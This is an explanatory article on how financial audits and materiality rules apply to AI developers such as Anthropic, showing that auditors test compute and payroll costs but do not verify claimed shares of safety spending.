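| Occurrence | Did the transaction happen, and was the company a party to it? | A customer really did use the model and owe the fee |
| Completeness | Has the company left anything out that belongs in the accounts? | The notes include a large chip order from late December |
| Accuracy | Did the company record the right amount? | The charge for a month's compute matches the contract price |
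| Cut-off | Did the company record it in the right period? | Compute used in December 2026 is an expense of 2026, even if the bill comes in January |
| Classification | Did the company put it under the right heading? | A salesperson's pay is not in research and development |
| Valuation | Is an asset or liability in the accounts at a proper amount? | The value of the convertible notes reflects the value of the shares |

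Auditors check financial statements for completeness and classification, but neither check verifies how much a company spends on safety. The completeness check covers the transactions and accounts that should be in the statements. US GAAP does not require a total for safety, so a company that leaves one out has not made an error. The classification check covers whether transactions are recorded under the right headings in the accounts. An auditor can object if a company puts advertising under research, but cannot check whether a research project counts as safety work because the accounts have no safety heading.

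### Testing controls and transactions

A control is a procedure that a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that two people must approve any large payment. An auditor who finds that the controls over an account work well can usually test fewer of the transactions in it.

To check transactions, the auditor inspects documents, repeats calculations and asks outsiders such as banks and suppliers to confirm amounts in writing. It also questions the company's staff, but the PCAOB does not accept their answers alone as sufficient evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. The only public evidence for Anthropic's 6% safety share is the company's description of its own calculation, which would therefore not satisfy an auditor if the figure were in the accounts.

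An auditor can test every item in an account, select particular items, or take a sample. According to Rijo, Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months, and more than 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000. The auditor might examine all of the first group and a sample of the rest. It can use the errors in a proper sample to estimate the errors in the whole account, but it can't do this with items it chose because they were large or looked suspicious. If the customers' bills come from automatic records of model usage, the auditor may be able to test all the records at once.

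Some errors are easier to find by comparing totals. Anthropic said that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. An auditor could predict the quarter's revenue from the new prices and customers' usage records, then investigate if the reported figure was very different. The PCAOB allows non-financial data in such comparisons, so an audit can use GPU-hours, the unit behind claims about a developer's safety share. If a company's chips ran for twice as many hours as in the previous year but its compute bill barely changed, its auditor would want an explanation. The auditor can make this comparison using total hours, without knowing how many were spent on safety.

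### Evaluating estimates

A company has to estimate the value of a convertible note, because no invoice shows what it is worth. The estimate often depends on figures that nobody can observe in a market, such as the volatility of a private company's shares. Accountants call these Level 3 inputs, and capefearadvisors expected them to be among the hardest matters in an audit of an AI laboratory.

The auditor has three main ways to examine an estimate. It can test the company's method, data and assumptions, make its own estimate, or check the company's estimate against later events. For Anthropic's notes, it may also be able to look at other investors' valuations. Amazon and several investment funds publish values for their own holdings in the company, as capefearadvisors found by searching their filings. These values are also estimates and may concern a different class of share, so a gap would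 not prove Anthropic's figure wrong. The company's shares have also had a market price since 19 November 2026, which should make the valuations in the 2026 audit easier than those in earlier ones.

Audit firms employ or hire specialists, such as people who value complicated securities, and could in principle hire someone who knows AI research well enough to tell a safety project from other work. Lack of expertise is therefore not the main reason that auditors do not check safety spending. They bring in specialists to help with figures in the accounts, such as the value of convertible notes, which changes the reported loss by billions of dollars.

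### Forming the opinion

Towards the end of the audit, the auditor compares any uncorrected errors with a threshold for what would matter to readers of the accounts. If evidence conflicts, such as when a supplier confirms a different sum from the one on the company's books, the auditor must find out why. Managers sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor, a second partner reviews the important judgements, and the firm then signs its report.

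An auditor's opinion covers only the years named in the report. SEC rules generally require three years of audited results from a company going public, but small companies and "emerging growth companies", a class of newer issuers with lighter duties, can provide two. Anthropic did not tick the box for either category on the cover of its amended filing of 2 November, so the audit reports in that filing should cover its results for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its balance sheets at the end of 2024 and 2025.

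Anthropic's 2026 figures are still unaudited. Accounting firms often review interim accounts under a separate PCAOB standard, but in a review they mainly question managers and compare figures, and they give no opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The difference between a review and an audit is large for Anthropic because it earned most of the revenue in its history after the last audited year. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS, and about $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's 6% safety share is based on a week in July 2026, which is also unaudited. The 2026 audit will cover that week's costs but will not check the percentage.

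### Critical audit matters

An audit report usually contains little detail about the work behind it. The main exception in the United States is the section on critical audit matters, which are matters that relate to accounts or disclosures material to the financial statements and that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. The auditor explains why each matter was difficult and how the audit addressed it, or states that there were none.

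PwC reported one critical audit matter at SpaceX, which concerned the company's long-term launch and satellite contracts. Auditors of other listed developers have mostly written about tax, lawsuits and revenue. For the 2023 financial year, Deloitte named two matters at Microsoft: how the company recognises revenue from its contracts, and its uncertain tax positions, which are tax treatments that the authorities might reject. Ernst & Young named uncertain tax positions at both Amazon and Meta, and also named possible losses from legal cases at Meta.

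None of these matters concerns the amount a company spends on AI safety. Such an amount would be unlikely to qualify under the definition, because even if it were difficult to calculate, it would have to relate to a material account or disclosure before the auditor could report it. The legal cases can involve safety indirectly. If users sue a developer over harm from its products, the auditor assesses how likely the company is to lose and how much it might have to pay. A developer could account for these claims correctly while spending very little on safety.

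It is less clear whether Anthropic's auditors have reported any critical audit matters. Before the public filing, capefearadvisors wrote that these first appear in a new listed company's annual report, not in the audit reports in its registration statement. But PwC's report on SpaceX was included in a registration statement and contains a critical audit matter. Emerging growth companies are exempt from the reporting requirement, though Anthropic did not register as one. When its auditor does report such matters, they could plausibly include the value of the convertible notes, the treatment of the huge compute contracts and the recognition of revenue.

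### An invoice for computing power

An auditor can check a bill for computing that may have supported safety work without checking the safety work itself. Suppose SpaceX sends Anthropic an invoice on 5 January 2027 for $1.25 billion of computing capacity that Anthropic used in December 2026. The amount is based on SpaceX's prospectus, which disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay that much each month until May 2029. The real bills may now be higher, since Deutscher describes Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX as worth more than $100 billion.

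The auditor would first check that Anthropic bought the capacity. It can read the signed contract, ask SpaceX to confirm the amount in writing, and look for the payment in Anthropic's bank records. The last check is harder when a supplier doesn't take cash. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips, as Rijo found in the exhibits to the October filing. Anthropic normally owes 9% a year on these notes and adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so a $100 million note would grow to about $109.3 million after a year. For that rent, the auditor would look for new debt instead of a payment and recalculate the interest.

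The auditor then checks the amount and the date. They compare the price on SpaceX's bill with the contract and look for any credits, such as a refund for days when the chips were not working. Although the invoice arrived in January, Anthropic used the capacity in December, so the expense belongs in 2026 and the unpaid bill is a debt at the end of that year. Recording the expense in January would understate 2026 costs by $1.25 billion. To find such errors, auditors check the payments a company makes in the first weeks of the new year for expenses that belong in the old one.

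Last, the auditor checks that the $1.25 billion is in the right place in the accounts. Many technology companies, including OpenAI in its leaked accounts, separate the cost of revenue, which includes the compute that serves customers, from research and development. Anthropic may not separate them. News reports give one sum for all its compute and infrastructure, and the $17.5 billion of operating expenses that Nolan reports for the third quarter includes the cost of serving customers, since subtracting it from revenue leaves roughly the operating loss. If neither the income statement nor the notes divide up the compute, Anthropic's auditor needs to know even less about what the chips were used for.

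Suppose a developer does divide the bill, and 60% of December's capacity served customers while 40% went to research. Its accounts should then show $750 million of the bill in cost of revenue and $500 million in research and development. The company works out the percentages from its own records of which jobs ran on the chips. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor has to test whether these records are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over them, and decide whether they are detailed enough for the audit.

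The auditor has good reason to be suspicious of how the company splits its costs between research and serving customers. Moving costs from serving customers to research makes the product look more profitable, because investors judge it by the revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. The auditor might therefore select some of the computing jobs that the company has labelled as research and check that none of them was answering customers' questions.

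Labels within the $500 million for research have no comparable effect on the accounts. Whether the company spent 6% of that money ($30 million) or 1% ($5 million) on safety research, it reports the same research and development expense and the same profit. The auditor may well see a project name that refers to interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, or to some other safety topic. But no rule requires the auditor to ask whether the job really was safety work, because no line in the audited accounts depends on the answer. Accounting rules group expenses by broad function or by what the company bought, not by the purpose of a research project.

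### A researcher's salary

Staff costs work in much the same way. Take a researcher who joins a developer's safety team on 1 January 2026 with a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $2 million, which she will earn in equal parts over four years. She costs the company $1 million in 2026, half in salary and half in shares.

If the auditor's sample includes a researcher at the company, the auditor can find her contract, confirm that she works there, compare her pay with the contract and the bank transfers, and check that her December salary is recorded in the right year. For her shares, the auditor checks the number, the award date and the estimate of their value on that date, then recalculates how the cost is spread over four years. The auditor also checks that her pay is recorded under research and development.

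If she leaves the safety team on 1 July to help train the company's next commercial model, the company's safety spending for the year falls by $500,000, but its accounts do not change, because both jobs are research. If she moved to the sales department instead, the company would have to record that $500,000 under sales and marketing rather than research and development, and the auditor would have a reason to notice. A developer could also say that it employs 200 safety researchers when it employs 100, and its accounts would still be correct if the other 100 did different research.

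Auditors sometimes ask what a company's engineers work on. Under US GAAP, a company can treat the cost of developing some kinds of software as an asset and spread it over several years, so its auditor may need to know whether a programmer was building such software or doing research. The United States also gives companies a tax credit for research, and an auditor checking the tax figures may ask whether a project qualifies. These accounting and tax tests depend on things such as how far a project has progressed and whether its outcome was uncertain, and they apply equally to research on making a model safer and research on making it more powerful.

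An auditor can check the amount a company gives away without examining whether the money supports safety. Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter came from a program that matches its employees' donations, some of which may support work on AI safety. When the auditor examines the charge for the full year, it will need to establish how much the company owed and what any donated shares were worth, neither of which depends on what the charities do.

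### What is inside and outside the audit

The table assumes a developer whose accounts contain no separate figure for safety.

| The auditor examines | The auditor does not examine |
|---|---|
| Whether the company bought the compute on an invoice, at the right price and in the right year | Whether safety researchers used any of it |
| The split between serving customers and research, if the accounts contain one | The split between safety and other work within research |
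| Total hours of chip use, as a check on the compute bill | The safety share of those hours |
| Whether employees exist and the company has recorded their pay correctly | How many of them work on safety |
| Contracts that commit the company to buy or lease compute | Whether a safety team receives the compute that managers have promised it |
| The value of convertible notes and share awards | The value of the company's safety research |
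| Likely losses from lawsuits over harm to users | Whether the company spends enough to prevent such harm |

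## Would a wrong safety figure be material?

The size of safety spending is a poor explanation for why auditors don't verify it. Auditors plan their work to find "material" errors, meaning those big or serious enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, and they let smaller ones pass. A few hundred million dollars of safety research may look small beside the $23.3 billion Anthropic lost in the third quarter of 2026. But a company could misstate its safety spending by more than the likely threshold for materiality, and its accounts would still contain no error.

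### Where the definition comes from

The American test for materiality comes from two Supreme Court cases about what companies tell their shareholders. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), TSC had asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to another company. A shareholder complained that the proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the vote, left out facts about how much control the buyer already had. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would lead companies to bury their shareholders in trivia, and set a higher bar. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available," as quoted in the PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010).

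In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to securities fraud. Basic had falsely told the public that it was not in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court judged whether an uncertain event was material by weighing how likely it was against how much it would matter if it happened. Even a modest chance of a merger can therefore be material to shareholders of a small company.

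In both cases, the Court was deciding which false or missing statements could make a company liable, whether they appeared in a proxy document or a press release. Neither case involved an auditor or a set of accounts. Auditors borrowed the idea for the narrower job of deciding how large an error in the financial statements has to be to count as material.

SEC staff consider the accounting definition of materiality the same in substance as the Court's. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99, 1999) quotes the Financial Accounting Standards Board's definition, under which an error is material if correcting it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report.

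Outside the United States, most auditors work from International Standard on Auditing 320. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025). Under that standard, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements, which is essentially the test Deloitte applied to OpenAI Ireland.

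The FRC is more specific than the Supreme Court about who these users are. The auditor considers the financial information that users need as a group, and ignores how an error might affect particular users whose needs may be quite different. The auditor may assume that users know something about business and accounting, read the statements with reasonable care and accept that estimates are uncertain. A shareholder who bought Anthropic stock mainly to support AI safety might well be a user whose particular needs the auditor ignores.

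### Turning the definition into amounts

None of these definitions contains a number, but an auditor needs one to decide how many transactions to test. The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to set a specific amount, known as overall materiality, for the financial statements as a whole. Suppose the auditor of a large company sets it at $100 million.

That amount is too high for some items. Readers care more about a $2 million loan to the chief executive than about a $2 million error in the electricity bill, so the auditor sets a lower amount for dealings with insiders. The FRC gives a pharmaceutical company's research and development costs as another possible case, because readers of a drug company's accounts pay close attention to those costs. The same could easily be true of an AI developer.

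Auditors also plan their testing around an amount smaller than overall materiality, because smaller errors can add up. If an auditor looked only for errors above $100 million, it could miss three of $40 million each, and the accounts would be wrong by $120 million. The smaller amount's name is performance materiality in international standards and tolerable misstatement in PCAOB standards. According to Ciferi, a vendor to audit firms, it is typically 50–75% of overall materiality, which is $50–75 million in this example.

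Finally, the auditor need not record errors below a level considered "clearly trivial". Many firms set it at around 5% of overall materiality, here $5 million. The auditor records anything larger and asks the company to correct it. At the end of the audit, the auditor adds up the errors the company has declined to correct and considers whether they are material, separately or together.

These amounts can change during the audit. The auditor has to reconsider them if the year's results turn out very different from the forecast it used for planning, and a lower amount may mean more testing.

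### The usual rules of thumb

To set materiality, auditors commonly start with a percentage of a figure in the accounts. The FRC says, for example, that 5% of pre-tax profit might suit a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or total expenses might suit a nonprofit, though higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. AuditAssistant's *Materiality for not for profits* reports that auditors commonly choose between 0.5% and 3% of revenue or expenditure. Auditors usually apply a higher percentage to profit than to revenue because profit is normally much smaller.

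No American rule sets these percentages. The Financial Accounting Standards Board considered setting some but declined, reasoning that a formula could not account for everything an experienced person would weigh. According to the SEC staff's summary, the board had seen one study suggesting that a rule of 5–10% of net income was widely used, and another that found little uniformity among auditors.

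In Britain, auditors of listed companies must publish overall materiality in their report and explain how they chose it. Most private companies are exempt, so the British accounts of Anthropic and Google DeepMind are unlikely to include the figure. American auditors don't have to publish it for any company. Investors in SpaceX, for instance, can read that PwC found the accounts fair "in all material respects", but not how large an error, in dollars, PwC would have considered material.

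### What the rules of thumb give for Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is not public either, but its filings allow a rough calculation. Adding the half-year and third-quarter figures that Rijo reports gives revenue of $33,242 million and an operating loss of $1,260 million for the first nine months of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the net loss at about $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. The last row of the table excludes that charge.

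| Benchmark for the nine months | Amount | Percentage | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33,242 million | 0.5–1% | $166–332 million |
| Operating loss | $1,260 million | 5% | $63 million |
| Net loss | About $104 billion | 5% | About $5.2 billion |
| Net loss without the financing charge | About $10 billion | 5% | About $500 million |

The highest threshold is more than 80 times the lowest, so the choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice between, say, 4% and 5%.

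Auditors probably wouldn't use the net loss as the benchmark, because the resulting threshold of $5.2 billion would be too high. That is about four times the operating loss and more than a quarter of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the period, which the research firm Sacra puts at $18.808 billion. Anthropic could overstate its revenue by $5 billion, turning the operating loss into a large profit, and stay under the threshold.

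The operating loss has the opposite problem, because it is close to zero and keeps changing sign. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but a loss of $693 million over the first half, so it must have lost $1,667 million in the first quarter. The third quarter brought another loss. If it earned $1,260 million in the fourth, it would break even for the year, and a threshold of 5% of the operating result would be zero, which an auditor can't work to.

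When profit is volatile, the FRC suggests that the auditor either use a steadier benchmark, such as revenue or gross profit, or adjust profit for exceptional items, as in the last row of the table. Revenue seems the more likely choice for Anthropic, although it has grown thirteenfold in a year and so is not steady either.

The auditor would use full-year figures, because its opinion will cover the whole year. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, 2026 revenue would be about $50.2 billion and the threshold would be $251–502 million. The same percentages of 2025 revenue, which was nearly $4.6 billion, give a threshold of $23–46 million. A $100 million error would therefore have been material in the 2025 accounts but might not be in the 2026 accounts.

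Anthropic's safety spending may well be above this threshold. Safety research would have used about $564 million of compute, not counting salaries, if half of the $18.8 billion went on research and development and the 6% safety share the company estimated for one week in July held for all nine months. Both assumptions could be quite wrong, and the 6% is a share of chip use rather than of cost, but the amount does not look negligible.

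### A gap of $600 million with no error in the accounts

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on compute for research. That is more than Anthropic spent in nine months on all its compute and infrastructure, including what it used to serve customers. The figure is still plausible, because Anthropic would reach roughly that amount in a year if it kept spending at its third-quarter rate and half of the money went to research.

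The developer announces that 6% of its research compute goes to safety, but the true share is 3%. For simplicity, every hour of chip time in this example costs the same.

| Compute for research | As announced | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Other research | $18.8 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total, as recorded in the accounts | $20 billion | $20 billion |

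The announced safety figure is twice the real one, and the $600 million gap exceeds every threshold calculated above except the one based on the net loss. Yet the developer's accounts are correct. They report $20 billion of research compute, which is what the company spent, and the loss for the year is the same in both columns. The auditor has no error to compare with its threshold, so it doesn't assess whether $600 million is material.

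A lower threshold would not expose a wrong safety figure, because the total for research would still be correct to the dollar. This would be true even if the auditor decided that readers of an AI developer's accounts pay special attention to research costs, as readers of a drug company's accounts do, and looked for errors of $50 million or even $5 million in that line.

The answer would be different if the same $600 million had been misclassified between categories that the accounts report separately. Suppose the developer reports research separately from the cost of serving customers, and records $600 million of customer compute as research. Its profit would not change, but two lines in its income statement would be wrong. SEC staff warn that a material error in one line remains material even if another error offsets it further down. An auditor who found this error would very probably insist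 on a correction.

### The argument from SAB 99

A good objection to this is that materiality has never been only about size. SEC staff wrote SAB 99 largely to stop companies and auditors from assuming that any misstatement below 5% is immaterial. The staff accept a percentage as a first step but warn that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a Commission rule, but auditors of listed companies take it seriously.

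The bulletin opens with a company whose errors inflate its earnings per share by 2 cents, or 4%. If the correct figure is 50 cents and analysts expected 51, an error below the 5% mark lets the company report 52 and appear to beat expectations. Hiding a failure to meet analysts' expectations is one of the staff's examples of what can make a small error material. A small error can also be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, keeps the company within the terms of a loan, increases managers' pay or conceals an illegal transaction.

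Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reports that Paul Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, had spent several years emphasizing that materiality analysis is not only quantitative. Experts at a meeting covered in the article, including the bulletin's architect, Lynn Turner, thought the guidance had held up well after 25 years.

If a small error can matter because of its subject, an error about Anthropic's safety spending looks like a strong candidate. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The purpose on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Someone who bought shares on those terms could reasonably want to know that a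 claimed 6% was really 3%. An investor indifferent to the mission might want to know too, since a developer that neglects safety may be more exposed to accidents, lawsuits and new regulation.

A court might not agree. Other investors might not care how a company divides its research, or might even be pleased that more of it went into products. Anthropic also published its 6% with warnings that it was a snapshot and not a measure of total safety effort, and those warnings are part of the "total mix" of information that a reasonable investor would have had. No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer's safety share is material. The answer would probably depend on how the company used the figure. A percentage that executives repeated to investors before a share sale would be much more likely to be material than one in a technical post about measurement.

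### Why the argument does not extend the audit

If the objection is right and investors care a great deal, a false safety figure could be a material misstatement under *Basic v. Levinson*, and the company might be liable to people who traded on it. But that would not mean the auditor had to check the figure.

The footnotes to SAB 99 limit its discussion of materiality to financial statements. SEC staff define a misstatement, for the bulletin's purposes, as "a financial statement assertion that would not be in conformity with GAAP." Another footnote explains that "qualitative" materiality refers to the circumstances that affect how an investor evaluates entries in the financial statements. The staff expressly leave aside whether something may be material to investors for non-financial reasons.

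The bulletin is about how to treat an error already in the accounts. In the 2-cent example, the company had broken an accounting rule, and the only question was whether the breach was too small to matter. The developer that claims 6% on its website has broken no accounting rule. Its investors' strong feelings about safety can make a small accounting error more serious, but they don't make a correct research total wrong.

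The same is true of omissions. An auditor can object when a company leaves out something that accounting rules require, such as a large lease commitment. The rules don't require a total for safety spending, so leaving it out is not an omission in the bulletin's sense, even if some shareholders want the figure.

Even inside the accounts, auditors do not test for errors that matter only because of their subject. The PCAOB tells them to stay alert for such errors but accepts that designing tests for them is ordinarily impractical. Investors might find any number of things important, and auditors have to choose their samples before they know what they will find. They therefore apply most of the qualitative factors in SAB 99 after a test has found an error.

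The international standard allows for readers with wider interests only in the public sector. The FRC notes that legislators and regulators are often the main users of public sector accounts and may use them for decisions that are not economic, and that the auditor should take this into account when setting materiality. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which is still a private company, so this passage does not apply to it. Even if it did, it would change how large an error the auditor tolerated in the accounts and would not add a safety figure to them.

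The result would be different if a developer put its safety spending in the notes to its financial statements. The figure would then be an assertion in the accounts, so the auditor would have to judge whether an error in it was material. The public purpose stated on the cover of the prospectus would be a good reason to give such an error a lot of weight. For the rest of the annual report, the auditor has a much lighter duty and mainly has to read the text.

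### Deliberate errors

The second part of SAB 99 covers companies that make small errors on purpose. A manager might move $5 million of costs into the next quarter to meet a target and argue that this is acceptable because the amount is immaterial. SEC staff reject that argument. Federal law separately requires companies with registered securities to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", judged by the care prudent officials would take in their own affairs. A deliberate false entry can break this law even when it is too small to affect the audit opinion.

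An auditor who learns of an illegal act at such a company must tell the appropriate managers and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. This duty applies even if the act has no material effect on the accounts. The statute defines an illegal act as one that violates any law or any rule with the force of law, which could include securities fraud outside the accounts.

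This is probably the closest that materiality rules come to covering a false safety claim. Suppose an auditor testing a compute bill finds an internal report that puts the safety share at 3%, in the same month that executives are telling investors it is 6%. The auditor would have reason to ask whether the company was committing fraud and, depending on the answer, to take the matter to the audit committee. But the auditor would have found the report by chance, since the bill can be tested properly without learning the safety share.

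## What must auditors do with a safety claim in the annual report?

A developer could claim to spend twice as much on safety research as it does and still publish correct financial statements. But if the claim appears in its annual report, its auditor must read it. Accountants call everything in an annual report except the financial statements and the auditor's report on them "other information". Most auditors outside the United States handle other information under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 720 (Revised)* (2015) or a national version of it. A false safety figure can be a misstatement under ISA 720 even though it breaks no accounting rule, but the auditor has no duty to look for such misstatements.

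Under paragraph 2 of the standard, the audit opinion does not cover the other information, and the auditor need not gather evidence beyond what the opinion on the financial statements requires. Under paragraph 8, the auditor's work on this information is not an assurance engagement, which is a separate job in which a practitioner gathers evidence on a subject and reports a conclusion. After testing the accounts, the auditor can therefore read the rest of the annual report using what is already in the audit files.

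### What counts as the annual report

Paragraph 12 defines an annual report as a document, or set of documents, that managers or directors prepare to tell the owners about the company's operations and financial results. It can include the chairman's statement, management's commentary on the year and the corporate governance statement, even if these are separate files. The auditor asks management which documents make up the report and arranges to get the final versions, if possible before signing the audit report.

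A standalone report on sustainability, human rights or product responsibility normally falls outside the definition of an annual report, because the company writes it for a different purpose. The same is probably true of a separate report on AI safety, but a paragraph on safety in the chairman's statement would count as part of the annual report.

Accounting rules sometimes let a company put a required disclosure outside the financial statements, for example in a risk report. The auditor must still audit that disclosure in full, because it counts as part of the statements. This does not apply to safety spending, because no accounting rule requires a company to disclose it.

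Other information is misstated if it is incorrect or otherwise misleading. This test is broader than the one for the accounts, where an error has to break an accounting rule. A claimed safety share of 6% would be misstated if the true share were 3%. An accurate figure of 6% from one unusual week might also be misstated if the company presented it as the figure for the whole year.

The test covers an omission only if the company has already raised the subject, so a developer that never mentions safety spending has not misstated anything. The IAASB gives the example of a company that claims to present the performance indicators its managers use but leaves one out. A developer could mislead readers in this way if its managers tracked the share of spending that goes to safety every month and it left that figure out.

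### How closely the auditor reads

The auditor must read all the other information, but how closely depends on what the text has to do with the audit. Paragraphs 14 and 15 describe three degrees of attention:

- Comparison with the accounts. Some amounts in the text repeat, summarise or give more detail about amounts in the financial statements. The auditor compares a selection of them with the statements.
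- Comparison with the auditor's knowledge. The auditor considers whether the text conflicts with anything learned during the audit.
- Staying alert. For text unrelated to the accounts or to that knowledge, the auditor watches for signs that something is wrong.

The auditor chooses which amounts to compare with the accounts, and may give priority to those that are large, important to readers or sensitive, such as executives' share awards. Fairly junior staff can do this work. Comparing the text with the auditor's knowledge takes someone who knows the audit well, and that person can often rely on memory. The IAASB lets the auditor decide whether to go back to the files or ask colleagues. On the audit of a large AI developer, the person who reads the annual report may well not be the one who saw a document about safety research.

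The main clues for an alert auditor are contradictions within the text and conflicts between the text and the general knowledge of the person reading it.

### Three sentences about research and safety

Suppose a developer's income statement shows research and development expense of $10 billion, and its annual report contains these three sentences:

- Research and development expense was $10 billion.
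- Of that, $600 million went to safety.
- Safety used 6% of research compute.

The research total is correct. The developer really spent $300 million on safety, and the true safety share was 3%.

The sentence about total research expense is almost identical to one of the IAASB's examples of an amount to compare with the accounts. If the developer had mistakenly written $11 billion, the auditor would very probably have noticed. But the main reason to trust the $10 billion is that the auditor has already tested the figure in the income statement.

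The comparison with the accounts also covers the $600 million, because the words "of that" present it as a detail of the research total. The IAASB gives the similar example of a company dividing its revenue between product X and product Y. But the auditor tests revenue thoroughly and may well have seen sales records for each product. For research, the accounts contain only the $10 billion total, and the auditor has had no reason to separate safety spending from the rest.

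The auditor could ask management for a reconciliation, a short calculation that links the $600 million to the accounts. Management might show $600 million for safety and $9.4 billion for other research, which add up to $10 billion. The true amounts, $300 million and $9.7 billion, have the same total, so the auditor could not tell from the reconciliation that management had moved $300 million of ordinary research into the safety column. The auditor would catch a developer that claimed $600 million for safety and $9.6 billion for everything else, because the total would be $200 million too high.

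The 6% is less closely related to the accounts because it is a share of chip use, not money. An auditor who used total chip hours to check the compute bill would notice if the annual report gave a very different total, but would have no figure to compare with the 6%.

The auditor therefore only has to stay alert to errors in the 6% figure. The IAASB gives a statement about greenhouse gas emissions as an example of text that may lie beyond the auditor's knowledge. An emissions figure closely resembles a safety share because both come mostly from records outside the accounting system and depend on what the company decides to count. An alert auditor might notice that another page of the report puts safety research at 40 million of 1 billion chip hours, which is 4%. If every page gave the same false 6%, the auditor would have no inconsistency to notice.

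| Sentence | What the auditor does | Error the auditor would probably notice | Error the auditor would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development expense was $10 billion | Compares it with the income statement | The income statement shows a different total | None, if the auditor selects this amount |
| Of that, $600 million went to safety | Compares the total, and perhaps checks the arithmetic | The parts do not add up to $10 billion | The true amount was $300 million |
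| Safety used 6% of research compute | Stays alert | Another page implies 4% | The true share was 3% |

### When the auditor knows that the claim is false

The auditor must act if a claim in the annual report conflicts with what they learned during the audit. For example, this duty would apply if the report gave a safety share of 6% but the partner in charge remembered a board minute in which the directors discussed a share of 3%.

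The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants also forbids accountants to be knowingly associated with information that they believe contains a materially false or misleading statement. The same rule covers statements made recklessly, and required information that a company has left out or obscured in a misleading way. The IAASB intends ISA 720 partly to help auditors obey this rule. The rule depends on what the accountant knows and believes, so a partner who remembers the 3% can't ignore it, though an auditor who never saw the minute has not broken the rule.

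The auditor first discusses the conflict with management and can ask for the evidence behind the 6%. Under paragraph 16, the auditor may then conclude that the annual report is wrong, that the accounts are wrong, or that the auditor's understanding of the company is out of date. For example, the 3% may have been a January forecast, made before the company doubled its safety research in the spring.

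Management might also defend both numbers, because the 3% could leave out work that makes models both safer and more capable, while the 6% includes it. The IAASB accepts that managers can have reasonable grounds for a different judgement, and that auditors find judgements harder to challenge than facts. An auditor could still argue that 6% is misleading unless the company explains what it counted, but there is no accepted definition of safety research to settle the argument.

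If the auditor still can't decide, it may ask the company to consult an outside expert or a lawyer. If that doesn't settle the matter, the auditor can take its own legal advice, consider whether the audit report should mention the problem, or resign where the law allows.

An auditor who concludes that the 6% is materially wrong must ask management to correct it, and must go to the board if management refuses. Most companies would presumably make the correction at this point. If the board also refuses, the auditor can, among other options, describe the misstatement in the audit report or resign.

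The British version of the standard, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 720 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), allows a more drastic response. In rare cases, managers' refusal to correct the text may make the auditor doubt their honesty so seriously that it can no longer rely on their evidence about the accounts. The auditor may then decline to give an opinion. A company could therefore lose its clean audit opinion for refusing to correct a false safety claim, even if every figure in the accounts was right.

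All these steps depend on the misstatement being material, which again is not only a matter of size. The FRC gives the example of political donations, which some companies must disclose above an amount that may be far below the auditor's threshold for the accounts. The auditor also considers the nature of the item before dismissing an error in it as too small. The same reasoning could apply to a safety figure.

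### What the auditor's report must include

When the auditor has received the other information before signing, the audit report must have a separate section about it. In that section, the auditor:

- states that management is responsible for the other information;
- identifies the documents;
- states that the opinion does not cover them and that the auditor gives no assurance on them;
- describes the auditor's own duties;
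- either describes any material misstatement that the company has not corrected or states that there is nothing to report.

For a listed company, the section must also identify any documents the auditor expects to receive later. If one of these contains a material error that the company will not correct, the auditor must try to tell the people who rely on the audit report about it, for example by issuing a new report or speaking at a shareholders' meeting.

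If nobody on the audit team has seen the 3%, the auditor will read the false 6%, find no conflict and state that there is nothing to report. That statement would be accurate, because the auditor would have no uncorrected misstatement to describe, but it would not mean that anyone had recalculated the percentage.

### Public companies in the United States

The duty is lighter for most of the developers with public accounts, because they are listed in the United States. Their auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2710*, which applies to the annual reports of companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and will apply to Anthropic's first one in early 2027. The standard does not apply to the registration statement a company files before selling shares. It is also old, and its opening paragraph matches that of *AU Section 550*, an American standard from 1975.

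Under AS 2710, the auditor has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate other information." The auditor must still read the annual report and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements. This check would cover a wrong total for research and development. If the company refused to correct the total, the auditor could add a paragraph about it to the audit report, withhold the report or resign.

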